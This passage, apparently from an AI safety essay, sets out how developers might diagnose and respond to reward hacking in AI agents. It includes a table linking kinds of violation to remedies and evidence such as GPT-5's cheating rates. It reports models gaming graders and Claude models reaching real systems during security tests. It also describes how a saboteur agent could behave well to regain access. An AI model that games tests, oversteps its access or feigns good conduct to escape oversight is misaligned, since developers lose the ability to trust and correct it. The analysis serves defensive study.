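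The post reports no experiments, so the case for a spillway is still theoretical. The o3 results make it somewhat more plausible, because they show that one model's conduct depended strongly on what it expected its grader to reward. But Jose and Stastny failed to protect a model with documents that approved of hacking, which is a reason for caution. Redwood Research would teach a specific motive rather than approval alone, but developers might use similar documents to teach it.

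### Matching the response to the diagnosis

The following table gives a reasonable first response to each diagnosis. Only some of these responses have direct evidence behind them.

| Diagnosis | First response | Evidence | Cost of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Clarify the instruction, or remind the agent just before it acts. | Clear advice about faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory puzzles from as much as 92% to 1%. | If the agent knew the rule, a clearer version may change little. |
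| Routine violation | Remove the reward for the shortcut in training, and reward honest work on the same kind of task. | Indirect. The Qwen team's monitor greatly reduced detected hacks, but nobody showed that they were habits. | If the agent was pursuing a score, it may switch to another shortcut. |
| Optimizing violation, in the wide sense | Make the score depend on the real result, and keep looking for new loopholes. | The Qwen team's block stopped the hacks that its inspectors could find. o3's conduct followed the reward it expected. | If the behavior was a habit, attempts may continue after they stop paying. |
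| Situational violation | Supply what is missing, or let the agent stop and report the problem. | A way to flag impossible repairs cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. | If the agent did not need the shortcut, it may keep using it after the repair. |
| Exceptional violation | Review the emergency, then write a procedure for it. | Cases from workplaces, such as Piper Alpha, but no experiment with models. | If the emergency was only an excuse, the new procedure may permit a bad shortcut. |
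| Sabotage | Restrict the agent's access, monitor it and preserve the evidence. | Mainly the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's defenses. None of the hacks examined here was clearly sabotage. | If the agent was cutting corners, the task or reward that caused it remains in place. |

When a developer treats a habit as malice, the remedy usually fails visibly. The developer restricts the agent and searches for a hidden plan, but the hacking continues because the faulty task still rewards the shortcut. Time and useful work are lost, though the restrictions limit the damage in the meantime. The greater danger is that the developer tries to train out the supposed malice with penalties that miss some hacks, which could teach the agent to conceal what it used to do openly.

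If a developer mistakes a saboteur for a habitual corner-cutter, the remedy can appear to work. Suppose the developer repairs the grader and gives the agent an honest way to stop. A corner-cutter should then behave better, but so would a saboteur that wanted to regain the developer's trust. The developer sees fewer hacks and restores the agent's access, giving a saboteur the opportunity it was waiting for. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because a saboteur has a reason to pass them.

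A developer who is unsure should therefore restrict the agent's access before retraining it, because access is easy to restore and retraining can change the behavior under investigation. Keeping a copy of the original model would let investigators go on testing it while the developer repairs the task.

Some cases may also need remedies from two rows of the table. After Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to both a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation would protect outsiders whatever the model's motive, but the developer would still have to change what the model had learned, because isolation would not make it care about them.
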